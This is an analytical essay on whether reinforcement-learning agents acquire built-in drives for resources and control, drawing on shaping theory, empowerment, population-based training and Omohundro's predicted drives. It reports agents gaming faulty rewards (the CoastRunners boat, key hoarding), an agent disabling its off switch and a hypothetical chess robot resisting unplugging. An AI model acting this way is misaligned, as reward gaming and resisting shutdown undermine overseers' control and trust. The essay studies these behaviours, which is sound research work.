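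Klassen also gives an example of what goes wrong without the second term. A bicycle loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. Going forward and back again now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and since this task has no discounting, the bicycle scores more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each move back, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did originally. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle that earned reward for driving towards the goal and lost none for driving away. It drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

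Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why such a reward need not amount to a drive. He proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without shaping whose initial estimates include the potentials. In the corridor, the shaping is therefore equivalent to starting with a high estimate of the key's value, which enough experience with an open door would correct.

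But the theorem covers only the best policy, so training could still leave an agent with a useless habit, as it did with the key-hoarding agent.

### Shaping in practice

According to Ng and colleagues, any other form of added reward can make the best policy worse at the original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Berner and colleagues write that they modelled OpenAI Five's reward loosely on potential-based shaping but that its guarantees don't apply. They don't apply to gold, for example, because a hero keeps the reward for gold even if it later loses the gold. A hero that gains 100 gold at the start of a game, loses it and gains it again earns 0.6 points twice, much as the bicycle earned points for each lap.

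The reward for health comes closer, since a hero earns points when its health rises and loses them when it falls. But the multiplier that shrinks rewards during the game prevents an exact match, because regaining health after ten minutes earns only 60 percent of the points that a hero loses for the same drop in health at the start. This establishes that OpenAI Five's reward could have made it worthwhile to collect more gold than it needed to win, but not that it did so.

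Baker and colleagues used a reward very close to the potential-based form in one test of their retrained hide-and-seek agents. The agent had to find a box, lock it and return to where it started. At each step it earned half a point for every unit of distance it moved closer to its current target, and lost half a point for every unit it moved away. The formula lacks only the discount factor, which was so close to 1 in their training that leaving it out made little difference.

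In robotics, however, designers have mostly used standard shaping, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*. In the paper's tests on a simulated humanoid robot, potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with standard shaping, but it was much less sensitive to the size of the rewards.

Designers can also easily get the form slightly wrong. Suppose that in the corridor, the designer forgets to set the potential to 0 when the agent leaves with the key. The agent then loses only 0.1 of potential by leaving, and fetching the useless key first is worth about 1.01, more than the 0.9 for walking straight out. So a reward for gold needn't make an agent value gold for its own sake, but this has to be checked for each reward function, and OpenAI Five's fails the check.

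### Agents rewarded for control

Some researchers build in a drive for control on purpose. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a general measure that would tell an agent which situations to prefer without reference to any task. They noticed that a bacterium's sugar, a chimpanzee's social status and a person's money all give their owners more options. They define an agent's empowerment as

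$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\,S_{t+n})$$

$A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, and $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent's sensors register after the last of them. $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that the sensor reading provides about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, whatever it actually does. If actions have predictable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce with $n$ actions.

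An agent in the middle of the corridor can reach three cells within two actions without a key and five with one. Its two-step empowerment, the base-2 logarithm of that number, is 1.58 bits without the key and 2.32 bits with it, wherever the reward is. If the door is open, the agent can reach all five cells either way, so the key adds no empowerment. An agent that maximised empowerment would thus have a built-in drive for control and treat keys as a means to it.

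In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues calculate the effect of an object on an open grid where the agent can move one cell at a time.

| What is on the grid | Five-step empowerment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.93 bits (61 reachable cells) |
| A box that cannot move | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lowest near the box |
| A box the agent can push | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, highest near the box |
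| A box the agent can push but not perceive | 5.93 bits |

An agent rewarded for empowerment would therefore stay near a box it can push and have no reason to approach one it can't. It would also avoid death, because every action then has the same result and empowerment is zero. Klyubin and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that anyone who doesn't know what to do should choose actions that lead to higher status and more power, money and control.

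This resembles what Turner and colleagues' theorems seem to imply an agent should do. But in those theorems, keeping options open follows from pursuing most reward functions, whereas the designer of an empowerment agent makes having options the objective. So if such an agent gathers resources, that isn't evidence for instrumental convergence.

Choosing actions to maximise empowerment can produce behaviour that looks acquisitive. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put an agent in a three-dimensional world of blocks, similar to Minecraft, where it chose actions by their estimated empowerment. The agent rearranged the blocks and dealt with hazards, which kept it alive and gave it access to more of the world. Agents with different bodies produced different structures. The agent estimated empowerment by sampling possible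 action sequences and did not learn a policy by trial and error, so the experiment shows which behaviour yields high estimated empowerment, but not whether training would produce that behaviour.

Klyubin and colleagues offer empowerment partly as a hypothesis about animals. An animal can't learn from its own death, so a general preference for control might help it survive in situations its ancestors never met. If this is right, people have a built-in drive for control because control is useful for many things. The evolutionary view would then be correct about where the drive came from, and the convergence view about why evolution favoured it.

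### Agents rewarded for novelty

A general built-in drive doesn't always lead an agent to take hold of objects. Baker and colleagues placed agents among the boxes of the hide-and-seek arena and, instead of the game's reward, gave them one for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

$N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ so far. The first visit to a state earns 0.1, and the hundredth earns 0.01. The researchers started everything in one quarter of the arena so that agents had more to gain from exploring. They then varied which facts counted as part of the state.

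The agent moved around and pushed boxes most when the novelty reward depended only on the boxes' positions. It moved the boxes less when the reward also depended on their rotation and speed. Box movement fell substantially when there were one to three agents and the reward depended on everything they could observe. A different novelty reward, designed for complicated observations, did only slightly better in that setting.

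A likely reason is that an agent rewarded for new box positions has to move boxes. If its own position and range-sensor readings also count, it can find new states without touching a box. The last version also changed the number of agents, so the longer description may not explain the whole drop. Still, the agents handled objects most when the designers had limited the count to objects. The hiders in the actual game learned to move and lock boxes without any such selection, because doing so kept them hidden.

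### Useful resources and the convergence argument

The argument for the convergence view assumes that some resources are useful, so an experiment without useful resources could not test it. That gives its defenders a good reply to the complaint that designers made the keys and ramps useful.

Given this reply, the experiments are still evidence that agents learn to acquire useful things that no one rewards them for acquiring. They aren't evidence that most tasks contain such things, because a researcher who locks a door and puts the reward behind it has already made the key useful. Testing that broader claim would require tasks chosen without resources in mind.

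### Worlds without trade

A critic can also object that designers build worlds that reward taking and give agents no way to trade or share. This is largely true of Gathering, where Leibo and colleagues gave each agent eight actions: four steps, two turns, standing still and firing a beam. An agent can't hand over an apple, make an offer or agree on a boundary. It can affect its rival only by eating or leaving apples, getting in the way or firing the beam. The agents could still share by not shooting, and they did so when apples were plentiful, but the experiment can't show that they would rather fight than trade.

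Adding an action for giving apples away would change little. Both agents get 1 point per apple, so the giver loses exactly what the receiver gains, and swapping apples benefits neither. Agents have a reason to trade only if they value or produce different things.

Suppose instead that one agent can pick only apples and the other only pears, one fruit each per step. Each gets 1 point for eating the other's fruit and 0.2 for eating its own. Both earn 1 per step if they swap and 0.2 if they don't. Tagging is now pointless, because an agent can't pick the fruit that its rival leaves behind.

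Whether they would learn to trade depends on the actions available. If each agent can trade only by handing over its fruit with no guarantee of getting the other's, an agent that keeps its own fruit and receives a gift earns 1.2, while the giver earns 0. The payoffs, 1.2 > 1 > 0.2 > 0, again form a prisoner's dilemma. If the designer adds an action that swaps both fruits at once, or does nothing unless both agents choose it, neither can cheat and the dilemma disappears. The beam and the learning algorithm could be the same in both versions.

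Wolfpack, the hunting game, provides evidence that agents of this kind cooperate when cooperation is rewarded. Leibo and colleagues varied the reward for catching the prey together and the distance within which a second wolf counted as present. Increasing either one raised the average number of wolves present at each capture. The same algorithm had produced the tagging in Gathering. The designers supplied the value of cooperation, just as they supplied the value of apples, so Wolfpack is not evidence of a natural inclination to cooperate either.

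OpenAI Five's designers could adjust cooperation with a single number. Each hero's final reward was

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

where $\rho_i$ is what the hero earned itself, $\bar\rho$ is the team's average and $\tau$ is a setting that Berner and colleagues call team spirit. At the start of a game, 100 gold is worth 0.6 points to the hero that collects it if $\tau$ is 0, and nothing to its teammates. If $\tau$ is 1, it is worth 0.12 points to each of the five, and a hero has no reason to take gold that a teammate could use better. Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted the heroes to play for the team, but they found that lower values gave clearer feedback early in training.

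Small choices about which actions agents can take also matter. When Baker and colleagues gave each hide-and-seek agent its own lock instead of one shared by its team, the agents could need far more training to develop their strategies.

The critic is therefore right that these worlds favour taking, which makes them weaker evidence of how often capable agents will shut others out. The counterexamples still stand, even if different rules would have let the hiders bargain for the ramps. A better comparison would put the beam and the swap in the same world, vary how scarce the fruit is and how much each agent depends on the other, and record which one the agents learn to use.

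## Whether machine-learning training is itself a selection process

The hiders locked the ramps even though their reward contained nothing about ramps. A defender of the evolutionary view could attribute this to training, which closely resembles natural selection because it weakens behaviour that earns little reward and strengthens behaviour that earns more. If training is natural selection, the hiders have an evolutionary past, and they are poor evidence that acquisitiveness can arise without one.

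Natural selection requires a population whose members differ, pass their differences on to their offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of those differences. A few methods for training agents meet all these conditions, but many others have no population.

### Population-based training

Training a neural network involves settings, called hyperparameters, that the learning algorithm doesn't adjust, such as the size of each update. Researchers often look for good hyperparameters by training many times. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to find them within a single round of training.

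1. Start a population of networks with different random weights and hyperparameters.
2. Train each network for a while by gradient descent, which nudges every weight in the direction that improves a training objective.
3. Score each network on the result that matters, such as its average return.
4. If a network scores poorly, overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better network.
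5. Randomly alter the copied hyperparameters and go back to step 2.

The score can differ from the training objective. In a toy example from the paper, a network has two weights, and its score is

$$Q = 1.2 - \theta_0^2 - \theta_1^2$$

The score is highest, at 1.2, when both weights are zero. Gradient descent can only follow a substitute objective, $1.2 - h_0\theta_0^2 - h_1\theta_1^2$, where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are hyperparameters. Two networks start with both weights at 0.9. One has $h = (1, 0)$, so training shrinks only its first weight. The other has $h = (0, 1)$, so training shrinks only its second. Trained separately, each stops at a score of 0.39. But if one copies the other and a random change then makes both hyperparameters positive, further training can bring both weights to zero.

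The copying and altering in steps 4 and 5 amount to selection with inheritance and mutation. Unlike biological offspring, the copy inherits everything the better network has learned. Jaderberg and colleagues mention earlier algorithms of this kind, called Lamarckian after the biologist who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during life.

Like natural selection, population based training selects only on current performance. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that this greedy copying can hurt performance later in training. Good hand-made schedules often keep the updates large for much of training, which improves performance only at the end. Because population based training favours whichever network is currently ahead, it tends to abandon large updates too early.

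### Capture-the-flag agents with evolved rewards

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) applied the method to rewards as well as hyperparameters. Their agents played capture the flag in teams of two, in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home, provided its own team's flag is there. Players can also tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and are sent back to their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

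Each player takes about 4,500 actions in a game, and agents that trained by self-play with a reward only for the result learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own table of internal rewards for 13 events that the game awards points for, such as capturing a flag. Learning and selection then had different objectives. Each agent learned by gradient descent to maximise its internal rewards,

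$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, w(\rho_t)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the game's points signal at step $t$ and $w$ is the agent's table. Selection acted on the tables themselves, according to how often the agents won.

Thirty agents trained in parallel, playing with and against each other. At intervals, the system compared two agents and estimated the probability that one would beat the other. If that probability passed a set threshold, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's policy, internal rewards and hyperparameters. Most of the copied values had a 5 percent chance of rising or falling by 20 percent. The agent then trained for at least 1,000 games before it could be changed this way again.

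Early in training, the agents' tables gave a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled. A value that changes only in 20 percent steps needs at least four increases along one line of copies to double, since $1.2^4$ is about 2.07. Late in training, the agents spent more time defending their own base, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

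The finished agents were better than strong human players. Teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two people. Two professional games testers practised against a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and won only 25 percent of games on newly generated maps. Agents with hand-tuned rewards for the same kinds of events stopped improving before they reached the level of strong human players.

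Defenders of the evolutionary view are right about the capture-the-flag agents. Tagging temporarily stops an opponent from acting, and selection had strengthened the agents' reward for it because it was associated with winning. That reward is a built-in drive by the definition used here, so these agents can't be evidence that exclusion arises without one. However, the game's makers had chosen which events earned points, and selection only adjusted how much the agents valued them.

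### Searching for the reward that best serves fitness

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked more generally whether a reward function selected by evolution would reward only what directly increases fitness, or also the means to it. They fixed a measure of fitness, tried many reward functions on a learning agent, and kept the one that led to the highest fitness over the agent's lifetime.

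In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, a Q-learning agent moves around a grid of 36 cells with two boxes in the corners. Food is available only in a closed box. The agent has to open the box and eat on the next step, while the box is half open, or the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness is the amount of food the agent eats in 10,000 steps. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions and compared the best overall with the best of those that rewarded only eating.

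| The agent's situation | Best reward function | Best function that rewards only eating |
|---|---|---|
| It has just eaten | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.7 |
| It is hungry and a box is half open | 0.1 or 0.2 | −0.005 |
| It is hungry and no box is half open | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.005 |

The best function rewarded the agent for opening a box, although opening one did not itself increase fitness. In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best function again rewarded opening boxes, so the agent "played" with them while they were empty, learned where they were, and was ready when the food arrived.

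The effect was larger in the second experiment. A bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm that stays hidden until the bird reaches it. Each time the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating (weight 0.15) and actions not tried recently (weight 0.99) | 408.7 |

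The bird rewarded only for eating gets stuck because its model of the world includes only what it can observe, so it keeps expecting food where it ate before. A strong reward for doing something different compensates for this error.

These results support the first half of the evolutionary view well: selection for one thing can install a built-in drive for another that only helps to get it. But Singh and colleagues' explanation of why the drive is useful supports the second half less well. The extra rewards compensate for the agent's limits, such as a short life or a poor model. In the box world, a simple reward for eating would be enough if the agent had enough time, a stable environment and a learning algorithm that finds the best policy.

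The box agent that was rewarded only for eating also opened boxes. It mostly stayed near one box, waited for it to close, and opened it again to eat. The agent with the best reward function ran between the boxes, which earned more food because the walk was usually shorter than the wait. Selecting the reward function made the agent better at handling boxes, but the agent did not need a built-in drive to start opening them.

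The search also differed a lot from evolution, because Singh and colleagues went through a list of candidate rewards almost exhaustively, with no breeding population or mutation. The agents couldn't store food, and the list had no reward for storing it, so the experiments don't show whether selection would favour hoarding.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent, also trained among many other agents, but its training resembles selection less than this suggests. Vinyals and colleagues built the group, which they called the league, to solve a problem with self-play. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, an agent that plays only its current self can cycle through the three strategies and forget how to beat its earlier versions.

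The league had 12 learning agents. Training regularly saved a copy of each, which no longer learned but stayed available as an opponent. After 44 days, the league had created almost 900 players.

The three main agents, one for each race in the game, trained to beat every player in the league. They played 35 percent of their games against themselves, 50 percent against all past players, and 15 percent against players they could no longer beat and past exploiters. Three main exploiters played only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. Six league exploiters trained to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to win against everyone.

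The system chose among past players by weighting each one according to the agent's chance $x$ of beating it. The default weight, $(1-x)^p$, favours the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used $x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of similar strength. With three past players and $p = 2$, the shares of games would be as follows.

| Agent's chance of winning | Share under $(1-x)^2$ | Share under $x(1-x)$ |
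|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1 percent | 18 percent |
| 50 percent | 28 percent | 50 percent |
| 20 percent | 71 percent | 32 percent |

The league made AlphaStar stronger. In a simplified test, main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Agents trained by self-play alone reached 1,519, nearly as high as main agents without exploiters, but their win rate against the past opponent they did worst against averaged 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for agents that also played past versions.

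However, the league never replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one. Main agents never reset, whatever their results. Once a main exploiter had beaten all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, the system stored a frozen copy of it and reset the learner to the network that imitates human players. In a breeding population, such success would instead lead to more descendants. Agents in the league learned through ordinary gradient updates, while the league changed which opponents they faced.

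### What selection copies and what gradient updates change

Gradient updates can train a single network without a population. They differ from natural selection and population-based training in what varies, what gets copied and how success leads to change.

| | Natural selection | Population-based training | Gradient updates to one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes | Hyperparameters, weights and sometimes rewards | The actions that one agent tries |
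| What gets copied | Genes, but not what the parent learned | The whole network, including what it learned | Nothing |
| What success changes | The number of offspring | Which network the others copy | The weights of the same network |
| What gets credit | A whole life | A whole network's results, plus single actions between copies | Single actions |

A basic policy-gradient method, the family that includes the hiders' algorithm, makes the last column more concrete. After some play, it changes the weights $\theta$ by

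$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. $A_t$ estimates how much better things went than expected after the action, so each action gets its own estimate of credit.

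Suppose an agent in the corridor picks up the key, wanders back and forth for ten steps and then leaves through the exit. Selection would either copy the whole agent, including the wandering, or not copy it at all. A gradient method with good estimates makes the pick-up more likely and the wandering less likely in the same update. Selection can also remove the wandering, but only when some variant wanders less and does better as a result.

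A more important difference is that gradient updates change the policy but not the reward function, while selection can change both, as it did in capture the flag. If tagging no longer helped to win, an agent with an evolved reward for tagging would still be rewarded for it until selection had gradually removed that reward.

Some algorithms fall in between, such as the evolution strategy that Langlois and Everitt tested on the off-switch grid. It learned to disable the switch, but so did Empirical Sarsa, which does not select among variant policies. The incentive to disable the switch therefore did not come from selection among variants.

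### Hide-and-seek and Gathering as control cases

Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiments suggest that agents can learn to shut rivals out without selection among agents. They report that the experiments needed neither population-based training nor evolved rewards. When they gave each agent its own network instead of a shared one, the agents still went through all six stages, though they needed more experience.

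The two agents that Leibo and colleagues trained in the game Gathering also learned to tag each other without selection among networks. Each network adjusted its own weights by gradient descent, neither copied the other, and no third network could replace either of them.

Both games resemble evolution in that each agent's progress creates new problems for its opponents. Baker and colleagues make this comparison, attributing much of the complexity of life on Earth to co-evolution and competition. They say that evolutionary arms races create "autocurricula", in which competitors keep setting each other new tasks.

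An arms race can explain why hiders came to need the ramps out of the way. But an arms race need not involve a population, inheritance or differences in reproduction, which the evolutionary view relies on. For example, two chess players who meet every week can improve their openings in response to each other without any reproduction or inheritance.

Competition, with or without selection, is a plausible cause of exclusion, which requires another agent to exclude. But agents can learn to collect things and avoid interruption without it. The agent that hoarded useless keys was alone in its maze, and the A2C agent that disabled its off switch had no opponent.

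### If all reinforcement is selection

The remaining defence is to count every form of reinforcement as selection. On this account, the variants are actions instead of organisms, and those that earn reward "reproduce" by becoming more frequent.

The analogy is better than it may sound, and for some learning rules it is exact. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions. It takes action $i$ with probability $p_i$ and receives a reward $r_i$ between 0 and 1. It then raises the probability of that action by $\alpha r_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other probability $p_j$ by $\alpha r_i p_j$, so that they still add up to 1. The average change in $p_i$ is

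$$\alpha p_i r_i(1-p_i) - \alpha p_i\sum_{j\neq i}p_j r_j = \alpha p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over all the actions. Biologists use an equation of the same form, the replicator equation, to describe a population. There, $p_i$ is the share of individuals of type $i$ and $r_i$ is their fitness. Types that do better than average spread, and so do actions.

Pinker, Zador and LeCun hold the evolutionary view that machines will differ from animals because natural selection didn't shape machines. But if reinforcement counts as selection in the relevant sense, every agent trained by reinforcement has gone through selection, and that reason no longer applies. They would then have to expect agents to acquire resources wherever doing so earns reward, which the task-dependent view already predicts.

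The wider definition also removes biology from the explanation. Suppose a person finds by trial and error that one vending machine gives the right change, and goes back to it. Under this definition the person has learned by selection, but nobody would conclude that the preference has an evolutionary origin.

I think a more defensible version of the argument is that human motives evolved over many generations and in many different surroundings, so natural selection could favour a general appetite for useful things. An agent trained on a single game learns only what that game rewards. Singh and colleagues make a similar distinction. In their experiments, the reward function captured what was true in every environment, such as the need to open boxes, while learning captured what was true in one, such as where the boxes were.

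In this version, the important factor is the variety of past environments. Gradient training can also involve varied environments, as when an agent trains on hundreds of tasks where money nearly always helps.

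## Omohundro's predicted drives compared with what trained agents do

Omohundro's list of drives covers more than survival and resources. He expected these drives in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", so each one can be compared with the behaviour of trained agents.

| Predicted drive | What trained agents have done | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | They had no way to change their own code | Untested |
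| Rationality | They chose fairly consistently between objects, but parts of one agent aimed at different things | Partial |
| Preserving goals | They kept old goals through later training but did nothing to protect them | Absent in small agents |
| Avoiding counterfeit reward | They exploited faulty scores and chased pictures of keys | Absent |
| Self-protection | They put off the end of an episode when that paid and hurried to it when it didn't | Partial |
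| Acquiring resources | They took ramps, territory and chess pieces that helped them earn reward | Good where the resource was easy to discover |
| Using resources efficiently | They saved what affected their reward, but some wasted time on useless keys | Partial |

### Self-improvement and rationality

Omohundro expected AI systems to rewrite their own software because a better algorithm would help them for as long as they exist. He doubted that keeping a powerful system away from its code would prevent this, since the system would treat the barrier as another problem to solve.

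The value of an improvement depends on how long the agent can use it. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step, but can spend ten steps earning nothing and then earn 1.2 per step. In an episode of fixed length without discounting, the improvement increases total reward only if more than 60 steps remain. In a task that never ends, it increases the discounted total with a discount factor of 0.99 but reduces it with a factor of 0.9.

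The agents in hide-and-seek and Gathering could not choose to improve themselves. They could move, lock objects or fire a beam, but a separate training algorithm made every change to their networks. Their behaviour is therefore not evidence for or against a drive to self-improve. Langlois and Everitt's whisky grid is a closer test, because the agent's choice affects its own abilities. Only two of the four algorithms learned to avoid the drink.

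Omohundro expected self-improving AIs to be rational because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Competitors and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that someone is already exploiting, but he thought a self-improving AI would also look for weaknesses that no one is exploiting yet.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how consistent trained agents' choices are. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents had one stage of training and the other 96 had two, usually with a different object in the second. They then placed pairs of objects in new mazes. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs and recorded which object the agent reached first.

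If an agent's choices are consistent in their sense, one score per object is enough to predict them. With scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the agent should choose A over B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

For example, an agent that chooses A over B 73 percent of the time, and B over C 73 percent of the time, should choose A over C 88 percent of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the data and used them to predict which object the agents would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73 percent of the time.

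The agents' preferences are roughly consistent, as Omohundro predicted, but his explanation doesn't fit. Nobody exploited these agents for being inconsistent, and their training never required them to choose between two objects. The consistency more likely comes from the networks' responses to colours and shapes. An agent drawn more strongly to crosses than to rings will rank many objects consistently without any pressure to do so.

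An agent can also choose consistently while parts of it aim at different things. In the CoinRun agent trained by Langosco and colleagues, a policy chose actions and a critic estimated future reward during training. The coin in the training levels always lay next to the wall at the end. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before it, but the policy moved the agent through all 114 times it reached the wall. Omohundro attributed much irrationality to conflicts between parts of a system and expected advanced systems to remove these conflicts. The CoinRun agent had no way to remove them, and its critic no longer affected its actions after training.

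### Keeping a goal without protecting it

Omohundro expects systems to protect their goals because a system with new goals may work against its old ones. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as a system so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products.

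Small trained agents have no model of their own training, so they don't protect their goals from it. The maze agents, for example, see only an image of the maze. Training also gives them no incentive to protect their goals, because a standard update credits an action with the reward that follows it in the same episode. An action that blocked all later updates would earn the agent no more reward in that episode, so training would not make the action more likely. An agent that knew about its training and could interfere with it might behave differently.

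Old goals can nevertheless survive further training. Brown and Young found that agents still valued the features of their first goal after the second stage of training, even when the second goal had none of those features. The mazes in the second stage contained only the new object, so agents lost no reward by continuing to value an old feature, such as a cross shape. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agents came to value that feature more and learned to value the new shape less than they otherwise would have.

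The order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. Someone who holds the task-dependent view would need to know an agent's whole training history, not just its latest task, to predict what it will pursue. But this persistence differs from the drive Omohundro described, because the agents did nothing to protect their old preferences and kept them only because training didn't remove them.

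### CoastRunners and counterfeit reward

Omohundro predicted that AI systems would guard against counterfeit utility, in which a system raises its measure of success without achieving the success it stands for. His chess robot keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to win games, it has no reason to tamper with the count, because that wouldn't win any, but if its goal is to make the count as large as possible, it can increase the number and stop playing.

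Trained agents readily exploit faulty measures of success. The best-known example is the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game CoastRunners, boats race around a course, but players earn points for hitting targets along the way, not for progress. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and driving the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

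Suppose the whole course has 30 targets, and the boat can hit the three in the lagoon every 10 seconds. After 100 seconds of circling, it has earned as many points as the whole course offers, and each further lap adds three more targets. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaped reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based, the same fault that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles.

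A defender of Omohundro could answer that the boat wasn't counterfeiting anything. It hit real targets, never altered the stored score, and had been trained to raise that score rather than to place well in the race. Omohundro himself says that a system whose goal is to raise a number is vulnerable to this kind of failure. The reply is fair, but it greatly narrows the prediction, because only systems whose goals concern the world itself would guard against counterfeits, and reinforcement learning trains agents with a numerical reward.

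The key-hoarding agent is a better counterexample. It sometimes chased the pictures of keys in its inventory display. This didn't serve the designers' goal, because the pictures couldn't open a chest, or the goal the agent seemed to have learned, because they weren't keys.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of failure seen in the boat and the key-hoarding agent. In goal misspecification, the training objective fails to capture what the designers want, as in CoastRunners. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns a goal that works in training but is wrong in new situations, as with the key-hoarding agent. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified reward scores well while doing something unintended, whereas an agent that misgeneralises scores poorly even on the reward used to train it.

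### Self-protection, acquisition and efficiency

Omohundro expected the chess robot to resist unplugging and, if the roboticist persisted, to try to stop him for good. The agent that disabled its off switch in the warehouse grid is a small example of the same incentive. The match is only partial, because other algorithms left the switch alone, and agents that lose reward at every step can do better by ending an episode early.

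The evidence for resource acquisition is better. Omohundro expected systems to gather resources early, both to use them for longer and to keep others from getting them. In the orchard with one entrance to each region, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the apples there for a long time. Omohundro also predicted that systems would explore to find new resources, but trained agents often explore badly. DQN never got out of the first room in Montezuma's Revenge, and the StarCraft agent trained without human games played worse than the game's "very easy" opponent.

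On efficiency, Omohundro proposed a "resource balance principle", under which a system should divide its resources so that an extra unit would add the same amount to expected utility wherever the system used it. In the chess variant where players may capture their own pieces, AlphaZero doesn't violate this principle when it takes its own queen in a game it will win anyway, because the queen adds nothing to its chance of winning. Go programs that give away points when they are safely ahead don't violate it either. The key-hoarding agent does, because it spends time collecting a key that adds nothing while a chest is still unopened.

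### Keys that no longer open anything

That agent also provides the clearest evidence on whether an agent can keep acquiring a resource after it stops being useful. Each chest takes one key, so with $k$ keys and $c$ chests the agent can open at most $\min(k,c)$ chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

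| | Keys | Chests | Most chests the agent can open | Value of a fourth key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training maze | 3 | 6 | 3 | One more chest |
| Test maze | 6 | 3 | 3 | Nothing |

In training, an agent could do very well by collecting every key it found and opening chests along the way. Langosco and colleagues think this rule was easier to learn than the intended goal because the agent got more frequent feedback from keys than from chests. The agent followed the same rule in the test mazes.

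The network did not change between training and testing. Collecting keys was a learned strategy in the first set of mazes because it increased reward. It became a learned drive in the second set because the agent kept doing it after a change in the number of keys had made the extra ones useless. Gradient updates to a single network produced the habit, without a population of agents competing or reproducing.

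Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. If the comparison is right, evolution and reinforcement learning are two ways that something useful can become something an agent seeks for its own sake.

The experiment does not show how strong the drive was. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent routinely collected all the keys, but they report only its average return, not how often it did this. The agent also lost little by collecting extra keys, since with their discount factor of 0.999, a 20-step detour lowers the value of the last chest by about 2 percent. And it could not learn from its mistakes during the test, because its weights were fixed and its network had no memory of earlier frames. It might have dropped the habit after more training with surplus keys, as Shah and colleagues'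 agents stopped seeking shields once they had experienced stretches without monsters.

### How easily training corrects a misplaced goal

Two other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show that the amount of training needed to correct such a goal can vary. In CoinRun, moving the coin to a random place in 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in new levels. Their maze agent, which had learned to go to the upper right corner because the cheese was always there, was harder to correct. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

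It is also hard to guess which goal an agent will learn. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape, but Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour for their agents.

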